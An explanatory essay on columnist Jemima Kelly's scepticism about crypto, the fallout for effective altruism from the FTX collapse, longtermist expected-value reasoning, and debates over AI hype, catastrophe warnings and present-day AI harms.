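# Jemima Kelly on effective altruism and AI hype

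## Jemima Kelly's career and the ideas she criticises

Jemima Kelly is a columnist at the Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper, where she writes about politics, society and ideas. She has for years been one of the paper's most persistent critics of cryptocurrency (digital money, chiefly bitcoin, whose transactions are recorded on a shared ledger called a blockchain). She has also written sceptically about effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and about people's hopes and fears about artificial intelligence.

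Kelly worked at the news agency Reuters from 2013 to 2018 and then moved to the FT, according to *Jemima Kelly*, her speaker profile for the HowTheLightGetsIn ideas festival. She started at Reuters as an intern, covered fund management and pensions, and then moved on to foreign exchange and financial technology, including early coverage of bitcoin. In *Despite Financial Times FUD, Bitcoin Is Not Crypto*, a hostile reply to one of her later columns, Rivi recalls Kelly highlighting bitcoin's fall from $500 to $300 in 2015.

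The date of her move to the FT is less clear than the festival profile suggests. Talking Biz News, a site that tracks business journalists' jobs, reported that she joined in 2020 as a "notebook columnist". But she was there by June 2019, when the listing for an episode of the FT's podcast *FT Alphachat* described her as "FT Alphaville's Jemima Kelly". She most likely arrived in 2018 and began the column in 2020. She now also writes features and travel pieces, and a quarterly column called "Adventures in Woo Woo" for HTSI, the FT's luxury magazine.

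Kelly made her name at FT Alphaville, the Financial Times's markets and finance blog. The FT launched it in 2006 for people who work in finance, and kept it free to read when most of the paper was behind a subscription. Its writers are opinionated and often rude, and they share Kelly's scepticism about crypto. When bitcoin passed $100,000 in December 2024, the blog published a mock apology to readers who had missed the rise. It said its current and former writers were "united in scepticism" and stood by every post since 2011.

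News reporters at the FT describe what happened and what the parties say about it, without giving their own opinions. Columnists argue a case under their own names. Alphaville writers combine the two, reading documents and calling companies as reporters do and then telling readers what they think. The FT's editorial board gives the paper's position in unsigned articles headed "The FT View", so a column by Kelly is good evidence of her own beliefs but not of the paper's editorial line.

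### Her case against crypto

In early January 2021 bitcoin's price had roughly quadrupled in three months, and enthusiasts were calling it the ninth most valuable asset in the world. Kelly wrote an Alphaville post denying it, and long extracts appear in DSHR's Blog's *The Bitcoin "Price"* (2021). The ranking came from bitcoin's "market cap", the price of one coin multiplied by the number of coins mined. With about 18.6 million coins, Kelly put the total at just over $665 billion. (The price she gives, $37,751, would make it about $702 billion, so one of the figures is probably a slip.)

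Her main objection was that market capitalisation is meaningful for a company but not for bitcoin. A company's share price multiplied by its number of shares is loosely what a buyer would have to pay for the whole business, and the buyer can check that price against its assets and profits. Without bitcoin's holders, there would be nothing left to own. She added that most of the coins hardly trade. By the estimates she cited, about a fifth were lost for good, more than 63% had not moved in a year, and the top 2.8% of addresses held 95% of the supply. The quoted price therefore came from trades in a small share of the coins and could not hold if many holders rushed to sell. As an example, she cited a pseudonymous Twitter critic's claim that a sale of just 150 bitcoin had cut the price by 10%.

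The point about assets is the stronger of the two. Thin trading also inflates the value of any company whose founder holds most of the shares, and counting addresses overstates concentration, because one exchange address can hold coins for thousands of customers. The 150-coin sale is one anecdote. DSHR's Blog found that Kelly had understated the problem by taking the dollar price at face value. Most trades were in tether, a token that is supposed to be worth a dollar, and the market in actual dollars was even smaller.

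Less than two months later, on 1 March 2021, the American bank Citi published a 108-page report, *Bitcoin: At the Tipping Point*, in which six strategists suggested that bitcoin could become the currency of choice for international trade. Kelly replied on Alphaville under the headline "Hey Citi, your bitcoin report is embarrassingly bad", and MacroBusiness' *Bitcoin ponzi generates ponzi research* (2021) reproduces much of her article.

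Kelly checked the footnotes. One graphic put the share of small and medium-sized American businesses accepting bitcoin at 36%. The figure came from a website called 99bitcoins.com, and the strategists themselves described it as "wildly optimistic" later in the report. They also argued that crypto's crime problem was overblown, writing that illicit activity made up just over 2% of crypto activity in 2019 and 0.3% in 2020, while fraud made up 13.46% of activity on American payment cards. Kelly followed the link to the Federal Reserve's figures and found that the card fraud rate was actually 13.46 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, which is about 0.13%. To the extent that the two rates are comparable, crypto's illicit share was therefore about fifteen times the card fraud rate in 2019 and about twice it in 2020.

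Citi told her it was correcting the mistake and otherwise declined to comment. Disruption Banking, a trade site, was kinder to the bank and questioned whether the report was meant for the average FT reader. The evidence supports Kelly, because the figure was wrong by a factor of a hundred whoever the intended readers were. Bitcoin has not become the currency of world trade, as the report forecast it might, but the strategists also expected crypto to move into the mainstream, and to a fair degree it has. By early 2026 investors could hold bitcoin through exchange-traded funds, and the American government had plans for a strategic reserve of it.

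In August 2022, after a crash in crypto prices, Kelly took the argument to a wider audience as presenter of *A sceptic's guide to crypto*, a five-part season of the Financial Times' Tech Tonic podcast. The FT billed her in the trailer, *Coming soon*, as an "avowed crypto sceptic", but she gave believers plenty of airtime. The first episode featured Michael Saylor, whose company MicroStrategy was buying huge amounts of bitcoin. The fourth, on whether devotion to bitcoin amounts to a cult, included Nic Carter, an investor who had recommended the Citi report as "very fair".

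That September she criticised the "maximalists", who hold that bitcoin is sound even if the rest of crypto is a swindle. Livera (2022) quotes her column at length and disputes it in *You Can Believe the Maximalists*. She argued that people who promote bitcoin have the same financial incentives as people who promote any other token, and that bitcoin is not really decentralised, since "miners" (the computer operators who process transactions and earn new coins for it) join together in pools and a few holders own much of the supply. MicroStrategy alone had almost 0.7%. Livera, who worked for a bitcoin company, replied that miners can leave a pool quickly. When a pool called Poolin suspended withdrawals, its share of mining fell from 12% to around 4%. He also pointed out, fairly, that having a motive to make a claim does not make it false. A motive is a reason to check the claim, as Kelly had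 done with Citi's footnotes.

Her tone has hardened since. *Crypto's murky core* (Tax Research UK, 2025) quotes an October 2025 piece in which she wrote that crypto had never been about innovation, only about "getting away with things you would not otherwise be able to". One of her examples was Donald Trump's token, which had made at least $350 million from its launch before losing more than four-fifths of its value.

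On 8 February 2026, when bitcoin was at about $69,000, Kelly published a column headed "Bitcoin is still about $69,000 too high", meaning that it was worth nothing. (The FT changed the figure to $70,000 when the price rose overnight.) The passages in CoinDesk's *Bitcoin bulls spot bottoming signs as longtime bears take victory laps* (2026) rest on the "greater fool" idea, in which a buyer pays for an asset that yields nothing in the hope that someone more foolish will pay more. When no such buyers are left, there are no earnings to stop the price falling. Kelly thought they were running out. Edwards (2026) reported in *Bitcoin whales and ETFs are bailing out of the market* that bitcoin had peaked at about $125,000 the previous October and touched $61,300 that week. According to Travis (2026), in *Is Bitcoin at $69,000 Still Too Expensive?*, Kelly emphasised that it had fallen under the most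 crypto-friendly American government ever.

Bitcoin fell further after CoinDesk took the sceptics' cheering as a sign that the bottom was near. *A requiem for Bitcoin* (Smith, 2026) records a price of $43,000 in early December 2026, more than a third below its level when Kelly's column appeared. Kelly was right about the direction, but the cause was not quite the one she gave. Smith, an economics writer, attributes most of the selling to fear that AI, now superhuman at mathematics, could break the cryptography that protects the coins. The price is also still far above zero, and higher than when Kelly wrote her post on market caps in January 2021.

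### A new technology she liked

Kelly likes some of what comes out of Silicon Valley. On 4 May 2023 she published a column praising Community Notes, a feature of Twitter (now X) that Elon Musk had been promoting since he bought the company. Today in the Markets reprinted it as *Has Twitter discovered a better way of correcting online falsehoods?* Kelly wrote that she had groaned when she heard Musk promise to make Twitter the most accurate source of information in the world. She listed false things he had tweeted himself, then looked at how the feature worked.

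A volunteer writes a note adding context to a misleading tweet, and other volunteers vote on whether it helps. The note appears only if enough people who have tended to disagree with each other in the past rate it helpful. Kelly preferred this to ordinary fact-checking, which she thought was valuable but too often "a political weapon". She thought that agreement among many people dilutes any one person's bias, that the label "readers added context" allows for contested facts, and that anonymity removes the reward for showing off. But most of the corrected tweets she had seen came from the left, and she worried that the notes would drift to the right if left-leaning users stayed away. Molly White, a crypto critic who had been a guest on her podcast, told her that she had largely stopped contributing since Musk took over.

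Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, an American journalism school, was less impressed. That June he told a meeting of fact-checkers that the experiment had mostly failed (Poynter, 2023). X has since let AI programs write notes as well, and Columbia Journalism Review reports that eight such accounts produce between 5 and 10% of the notes the public sees each day, though human users still vote on them. Whoever was right, the column is useful for reading Kelly's other work because it shows that she could dislike the man promoting a mechanism and still judge the mechanism separately. It is only one column, however, and the voting system that won her over is a modest invention.

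### Effective altruism and the risks of AI

Effective altruism (EA) has roots in the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that if you would ruin your clothes to save a child drowning in front of you, you have as much reason to give money that would save a child far away. In 2007 two former hedge fund analysts founded GiveWell to work out which charities do the most good per dollar. Two years later the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill set up Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give away at least a tenth of their income. Much of the early money went to cheap, well-tested health measures such as malaria nets.

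*Earning to give* means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. The reasoning is that a banker who gives away half of a large salary might pay for several charity workers, and that someone less generous would take the job if she turned it down. Critics usually start by pointing out that this reasoning leaves out any harm the job itself does.

*Longtermism* is the view that improving the long-term future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. It leads quickly to *existential risk*, a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, because extinction would cost all the lives that might have followed as well as the present ones. Longtermists often make the case with *expected value*: take the value of each possible outcome, multiply it by its probability, and add up the results. In a 2013 paper the philosopher Nick Bostrom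 supposed that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

or a hundred million lives. Almost no ordinary charity can compete with that. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody can measure either of the numbers that go into it, and some philosophers think that a method which lets tiny probabilities of vast benefits outweigh everything else has gone wrong somewhere.

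*AI safety* is research and policy work meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including catastrophe. It does not depend on longtermism. If AI had even a 1% chance of killing everyone alive today, the expected toll would be about 80 million people, without counting future generations.

EA took up AI risk partly because of Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned that a machine much cleverer than people might pursue goals they could not correct. The subject also fitted the way effective altruists choose causes. They look for problems that are large, solvable and neglected, and very few researchers worked on this one in the mid-2010s. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, made AI risk a major priority in 2016. The next year it granted $30 million to OpenAI,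 then a non-profit laboratory. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at one in ten, which he presented as his own judgement. In February 2022 the Future Fund of the crypto exchange FTX became a second large source of money. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had gone into finance to earn money to give away.

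## Effective altruism and longtermism after the collapse of FTX

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after customers rushed to withdraw their money and the exchange could not pay them. Bankman-Fried had let Alameda Research, a trading firm he also owned, use their deposits. A year later a New York jury convicted him of seven charges of fraud and conspiracy, as Prospect reported, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. His connection with effective altruism began when he was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Táíwò and Stein, in *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, describe how MacAskill pitched earning to give to him there. Bankman-Fried took the advice and became a securities trader, then worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, before going into crypto. By 2022 he was the largest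 single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects, according to 80,000 Hours (2022), a careers advice charity that MacAskill co-founded. MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the FTX Future Fund, and he and all its staff resigned when the exchange failed.

The collapse of FTX linked effective altruism to crypto, a subject Kelly had already covered. But searches for her name alongside FTX, Bankman-Fried, MacAskill, Musk and longtermism found no column on effective altruism or its philosophy. Most of the FT is behind a subscription, so she may well have written one. The closest result was a remark about crypto in MoneyWeek's *Crypto is "Monopoly money"*, which takes its headline from her. The FT also ran a long essay by Martin Sandbu on whether effective altruism could survive Bankman-Fried's fall. The arguments below are other people's and are not evidence of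 Kelly's views.

Those critics have claimed that effective altruism's ideas led Bankman-Fried to commit fraud, that the movement made a fraudster look reputable, and that its ideas are wrong regardless of what he did. People often conflate these claims, though evidence for one may not support another.

### Whether the ideas led to the fraud

The case for blaming the philosophy starts from the fact that a second million dollars does less for its owner than the first, so a selfish person should be wary of betting the first to win the second. A charity, however, can buy roughly as many malaria nets with the second million as with the first, so someone who plans to give everything away has reason to take risks that would be foolish for anyone else, as long as the expected value is positive.

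Bankman-Fried took expected-value reasoning very far. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it. With some caveats, he said he would play and keep playing. Each round multiplies the expected value by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by about 22%, but the chance that anything is left after ten rounds is 0.51¹⁰, or about one in 840.

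A taste for enormous gambles does not make anyone a thief, but Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, gave some evidence at Sam Bankman-Fried's trial of how his beliefs could connect the two. She testified that he called himself a utilitarian, meaning that he thought the right act is whichever produces the most well-being overall, and that he did not think rules against lying and stealing fitted into that. To someone who thinks this way and also favours enormous gambles, gambling with customers' deposits can look like a duty. Wenar (2024), in *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, calls the philosophy "ruinous" and wants it put on trial along with Bankman-Fried.

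MacAskill responded within days of the collapse in *A personal statement on FTX*. If those involved had committed fraud, he wrote, "they entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". His book *What We Owe the Future*, published that August, had already warned that calculations justifying a harmful act by its good results are almost never correct in practice.

That answers the charge that effective altruism recommends fraud, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that the movement's habits of thought made fraud easier for someone already inclined to it, because we can't tell from a warning in a book what a reader took from the rest. 80,000 Hours seems to have recognized this problem. Its research head, Rob Wiblin, had interviewed Bankman-Fried for its podcast in February 2022. After the collapse, he published clarifications of his own views on diminishing returns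 and risk aversion, which addressed weaknesses in how the episode had discussed the subject.

Bankman-Fried's altruism may also have been partly an act, in which case it can hardly have been what drove him. Mounk, in *The Problem with Effective Altruism*, points out that he made a show of personal modesty while spending enormous sums on luxury. Ellison's testimony is good evidence of how he talked about ethics, and it makes it plausible that his ethics had some influence on his appetite for risk. But the jury convicted him of deceiving people about their money, and plenty of others took the same career advice without doing that.

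### The movement's good name

It is much easier to show that effective altruism helped Bankman-Fried's reputation. In an interview released in April 2022, 80,000 Hours presented him as a positive example of someone ambitiously pursuing a high-impact career. On 17 November, six days after the bankruptcy, it added a note: "To say the least, we no longer endorse that."

The movement got money in return. Mounk reports that the Future Fund gave $30 million to a British effective altruist charity and that MacAskill was on the boards of both, though MacAskill describes his role at the fund as advisory. Even if he knew of no fraud, this was a problem, because the people best placed to ask awkward questions about Bankman-Fried were also planning how to spend his fortune.

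Gerard (2023), in *Ineffective altruism*, is scathing about the movement but treats most of its members as victims. He calls Bankman-Fried's relationship with them "affinity fraud", in which a swindler wins a group's trust by being one of them. He argues that the hard-working people in effective altruism "were cheated as badly" as FTX's creditors, and that many of their projects lost their funding overnight. This reading fits MacAskill's statement, in which he wrote of his rage at Bankman-Fried and of "self-hatred for falling for this deception".

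Bankman-Fried also deceived many people outside effective altruism. Prospect recalls statesmen, celebrities and business leaders coming to pay their respects to him, a man whose fortune was put at $26.5 billion. But effective altruists had earlier warning than most. Gerard cites a Semafor report that trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism reviewed allegations of unethical business practices by Bankman-Fried, a former colleague, and took no action. The allegations went back to 2018, when he had only Alameda.

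Gerard also argues that longtermism gave cover to lobbying. Bankman-Fried's main political fund, Protect Our Future, said it existed to prevent pandemics, but Gerard says it was really trying to put pro-crypto candidates into safe Democratic seats. This account is too simple, because the fund spent by far the most on Carrick Flynn, a researcher from effective altruist circles who campaigned on pandemic prevention and lost his primary in Oregon. The money could have served both purposes, and it is hard to tell from outside which mattered more to Bankman-Fried.

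Scharpf's *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (2026) makes the same accusation years after FTX collapsed, this time against the technology industry in general. Scharpf, who founded a health enterprise and trained in development economics, objects that effective altruists did not invent cost-effective philanthropy. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complains that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. It adds that Manifund, a fundraising body within the movement, recently hired Ellison as an administrator, "against considerable uproar". One administrative job proves little, and someone who pleaded guilty and testified still needs to work. Where the money goes is a more serious concern. Soon after the collapse, Táíwò and Stein had warned that the movement would become "a lab and playground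 for wealthy donors" unless it changed course.

### Whether the ideas are wrong anyway

Effective altruism could be mistaken even if it was blameless in the FTX affair, and a crook can give to a good cause. The movement's oldest idea, Singer's claim that distance does not weaken the duty to help, has held up rather well. Even Gerard says it "isn't a bad idea" and that most of his readers should probably put in more effort.

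Earning to give is more open to attack. McBain (2023), in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion*, sets out the reasoning as MacAskill might have put it to a gifted student. A doctor in a poor country who performs ten life-saving operations a week might save 500 lives a year, while a banker who pays the salaries of ten such doctors would save 5,000. This calculation leaves out any harm done in earning the money, which in Bankman-Fried's case came to billions of dollars of other people's money. It also assumes that ten more doctors are available and that only a lack of pay is holding them back. A careful supporter can include all of this in the calculation and may then give different advice. That keeps the principle intact but makes the advice much less certain than the original calculation suggested.

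Wenar goes further and attacks the charities themselves. He suggests asking effective altruists how many people they have killed. His point is that aid has harmful side effects and that donors rarely hear about them. Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, called the essay one of two "mighty takedowns" to appear after the sentencing, but found a reply by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew "rather sensible". Any estimate of what a charity achieves should include side effects, and they are a reason to give elsewhere when they outweigh the benefits. But if a programme saves many more people than it harms, stopping it also leads to deaths.

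Most of the philosophical criticism is now about longtermism. Critics such as the philosopher Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, regard the turn from global poverty and factory farming to the far future as a change for the worse. MacAskill's case for longtermism rests on three premises, which Farsight's *Treacherous Utopia* quotes from the opening of his book: that people not yet born matter morally, that there may be very many of them, and that what we do now can improve their lives. Few people would flatly deny the first two, but problems arise when someone tries to quantify the third.

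Suppose a donor has $1 million. (The figures here are only an illustration, and they are not Kelly's.) If it costs $5,000 to save a life with malaria nets, the money saves

1,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 200 lives.

Now suppose that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and that the same million dollars would cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion. In expectation it saves

10¹² × 10⁻⁹ = 1,000 lives,

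and the donor should forget about the nets. But if the money cuts the risk by only one in ten billion, it saves

10¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ = 100 lives,

and the nets win. The two options come out equal at one in five billion. No experiment could tell a donor which side of that line a project falls on, because humanity cannot go extinct a few billion times while someone keeps count. The project might even raise the risk. With malaria nets, researchers can compare villages that got them with villages that did not.

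Larger populations make this worse. Gerard mocks longtermists for counting 10⁵⁴ future people, most of them simulated on computers. A one in 10⁵⁰ chance of saving them all would be worth 10,000 lives, fifty times as many as the nets, almost entirely because the imagined population is so large.

A separate dispute concerns what "saving" means here. A child saved from malaria would otherwise have died, whereas most of the trillion would otherwise never exist, and some philosophers deny that this wrongs anybody. Anyone who agrees with them can accept every number above and still buy the nets. Longtermists usually answer that a life worth living is good whenever it happens, and that we already accept duties to people not yet born, for instance when we bury nuclear waste carefully.

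Defenders of longtermism also say that critics take their calculations too literally. *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, a reply to the critic Émile Torres, accuses Torres of cutting the words "for standard utilitarians" from the start of a sentence by Bostrom. Bostrom was working out what follows from an ethical view he does not hold. MacAskill and his co-author Hilary Greaves likewise consider whether their argument holds if total utilitarianism is false. On this view, philosophy papers are not instructions for spending money. The complaint about the quotation is fair, but the general defence is less convincing because the Future Fund was set up to spend money on longtermist causes.

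The better reply is that a donor has to guess either way. Anyone who buys the nets because they save more lives is assuming, in the example, that the other project cuts the risk by less than one in five billion, and nobody has measured that either. The case also doesn't always depend on a trillion future people. If $1 million cut the risk of extinction by one in ten million, it would save 800 of the roughly eight billion people alive today in expectation, four times as many as the nets. This avoids the argument about people who may never exist, but the donor still needs some reason to believe the one in ten million figure.

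## AI hype and warnings of AI catastrophe

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the month FTX failed, and newspapers soon covered generative AI, which produces text, images, code and other content, heavily. Kelly may well have written about it, but searches by name found no column of hers on AI. Her HowTheLightGetsIn profile does not list AI among her subjects. It quotes her as saying "The hunger for 'content' is keeping us culturally stuck", which a reader could apply to AI-generated content, but the profile does not make that connection. It therefore remains unknown whether she is an AI sceptic, how she describes AI safety researchers, whether she ties them to effective altruism and whether her views have changed since 2022.

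Sceptics of AI tend to argue that it can do less than its makers claim, that investors are putting in more than they will get back, that warnings of catastrophe are a form of advertising, and that those warnings distract from harm AI is already causing. Someone can believe any one of these claims and reject the rest. In what follows, only the references to Kelly's writing on crypto are evidence of her opinions.

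### What AI can do and what it earns

*AI hype* means claims about AI's abilities, effects or profits that go beyond the evidence for them. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) examined company websites, blog posts and interviews by well-known Silicon Valley figures, and articles in the New York Times. He traces the hype around chatbots to the interplay between privileged promoters and a "media frenzy", with the public and politicians both influenced by the hype and contributing to it.

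That explains how a claim spreads, but a heavily promoted claim can still be true. In early 2023 a columnist had good reason to doubt the grander claims about chatbots, which invented references and made arithmetic mistakes. By late 2026 it is no longer true that AI's abilities are overstated in general, because AI is superhuman at mathematics. If Smith is right about why bitcoin fell this year, Kelly's forecast came true largely because another much-hyped technology turned out to be powerful.

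Skill at mathematics does not make an AI system reliable at everything. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but it cannot check a chatbot's answer about somebody's pension in the same way. A sceptic in 2026 has to specify which ability a company is overstating, and for which job.

Investors could lose money even if AI works well. Trains worked in the 1840s, but many people who bought British railway shares in that decade's boom lost their savings. Suppose, for illustration, that a company spends $100 billion on chips that last five years. It needs to make $20 billion a year from them, after running costs, just to get its money back without interest. If better chips make them obsolete after three years, it needs about $33 billion a year. The same AI could therefore be a good or bad investment depending on how long the chips remain useful.

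Kelly's objection to bitcoin, that no assets or earnings back its price, is hard to apply to AI companies, which have customers and financial accounts. Their shares may still be far too expensive, but showing that requires forecasting their earnings.

### Warnings as advertising

Critics use the phrase *doom narrative* for public warnings that AI could destroy or disempower humanity. They suspect that such warnings make the product look more impressive. A company that says its software might one day overpower humanity implies that it is building the most important machine in history, and investors may pay more for a share in that than in a better office assistant. *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026), an Irish Times column, presents a version of this criticism. The summary under its headline links apocalyptic ideas to a "viciously recursive AI hype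 cycle" and to the industry's "abysmal hunger for investment capital".

It is quite plausible that companies gain from such talk. It is harder to show that they talk this way because they gain from it. Either way, as with bitcoin's promoters, a motive does not make the claim false, though it does weaken it as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and that a company would warn of it with 90% probability if it were real and 60% if it were not. Hearing the warning should raise the reader's estimate to

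(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%.

Now take a scientist with nothing to sell, who would speak up with 50% probability if the danger were real and 10% if it were not. That warning should raise the estimate to

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 36%.

These numbers are invented too, but they show why it matters who gives a warning. They also show that a self-interested warning is at worst uninformative, and so is no reason to lower our estimate of the danger.

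The warnings of spring 2023 came from people inside and outside the companies selling AI. OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to the model behind ChatGPT, on 14 March. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind these systems, left Google to warn about AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who all had AI to sell, as well as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian academic and another pioneer of the field.

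The advertising theory fits the three executives best. It fits Hinton badly, since he gave up a job at an AI company to speak. It also doesn't easily explain the open letter's call to stop training new models, although Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company a few months later. The independent scientists still influence one another, because they read each other's work and sign each other's letters, so later signatures add much less evidence than the first.

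Some critics suspect effective altruism of being behind the warnings, and the two are connected. A University of Edinburgh article on the "doomers" and "boomers" of OpenAI's 2023 boardroom crisis notes that some board members had ties to effective altruism, and that the movement funds AI safety research. It also describes the British government as apparently "in the thrall of the doomers". In April 2023, Ian Hogarth called for a slowdown in "the race to God-like AI" in Kelly's newspaper, and the government later put him in charge of its AI taskforce.

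Money from effective altruists helps explain why the field grew, and it may influence which questions researchers ask. But effective altruists have different motives from companies selling software, and these can conflict. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and put the company at risk for a few days, which made no sense as marketing. However, the board said it dismissed him because he had not been candid with it, so the episode is weak evidence about anyone's fear of AI.

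Companies can also gain by playing down the danger. The same month, Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, warned against letting "speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions" crowd out more immediate challenges. Meta makes AI models and had an obvious interest in avoiding rules based on those predictions. Readers who discount Altman's warning because of his job should discount Clegg's reassurance for the same reason, and look for evidence that doesn't depend on either of them.

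### Whether the warnings distract from present harms

Clegg's remark was a version of the distraction argument, which usually comes from people who don't sell AI. Researchers in AI ethics, a field related to AI safety, mostly study current harms, such as biased algorithms, surveillance and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against bias in AI, argued in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

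The reasoning is that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a frightening story can draw attention away from a duller one. But that attention might come from subjects unrelated to AI, and a scare about AI might make people more curious about its other harms. Which effect is larger is a question of fact, and Buolamwini's version is useful because it names two things that can be checked, laws and money.

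The 2023 evidence on laws mostly goes against her. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". (President Trump revoked it in January 2025.) Between June and November 2023, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, election interference and other present-day problems. Bills are easy to introduce, so these are better evidence of attention to such problems than of results.

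Britain's AI Safety Summit that November is the best example supporting her argument. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth had to cover all of democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers replied that existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with bias, misinformation and automation. That division of work is reasonable if those bodies do deal with these problems.

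Funding for work on AI's present harms also continued after the warnings of spring 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 (about $114,000 a year) and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another group concerned with present harms, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, without saying over how long. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so some of this money may reflect their thinking before the warnings began.

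Public interest is harder to interpret. After the spring of 2023, Google searches for "AI ethics" ran about one standard deviation (a measure of normal variation) above their level in the months after ChatGPT's release. Searches for algorithmic bias rose by half as much, while those for lethal autonomous weapons fell by about the same amount. General excitement about AI could explain all of these changes. In a statistical model designed to remove the effect of that excitement, using searches since January 2022, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk goes with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in interest in copyright and a rise of 0.3 in interest in the Algorithmic Justice League. The model shows no clear effect for most other subjects. It is a rough guide at best, because it assumes that no other hidden cause drives both kinds of search, which is unlikely.

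The figures give no sign of the large diversion that Buolamwini feared, at least in the first months, when warnings of extinction were newest. A smaller diversion is still possible. Spending on present harms may have risen less than it would have without the warnings, and nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without them. The worry has some basis, since environmentalists who work on habitat loss sometimes complain that climate change takes all the attention.

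The distraction argument also depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Some diversion of attention is justified if the danger is serious, but if it is negligible, ministers waste any time they spend on it, even if campaigns against biased algorithms lose no funding.
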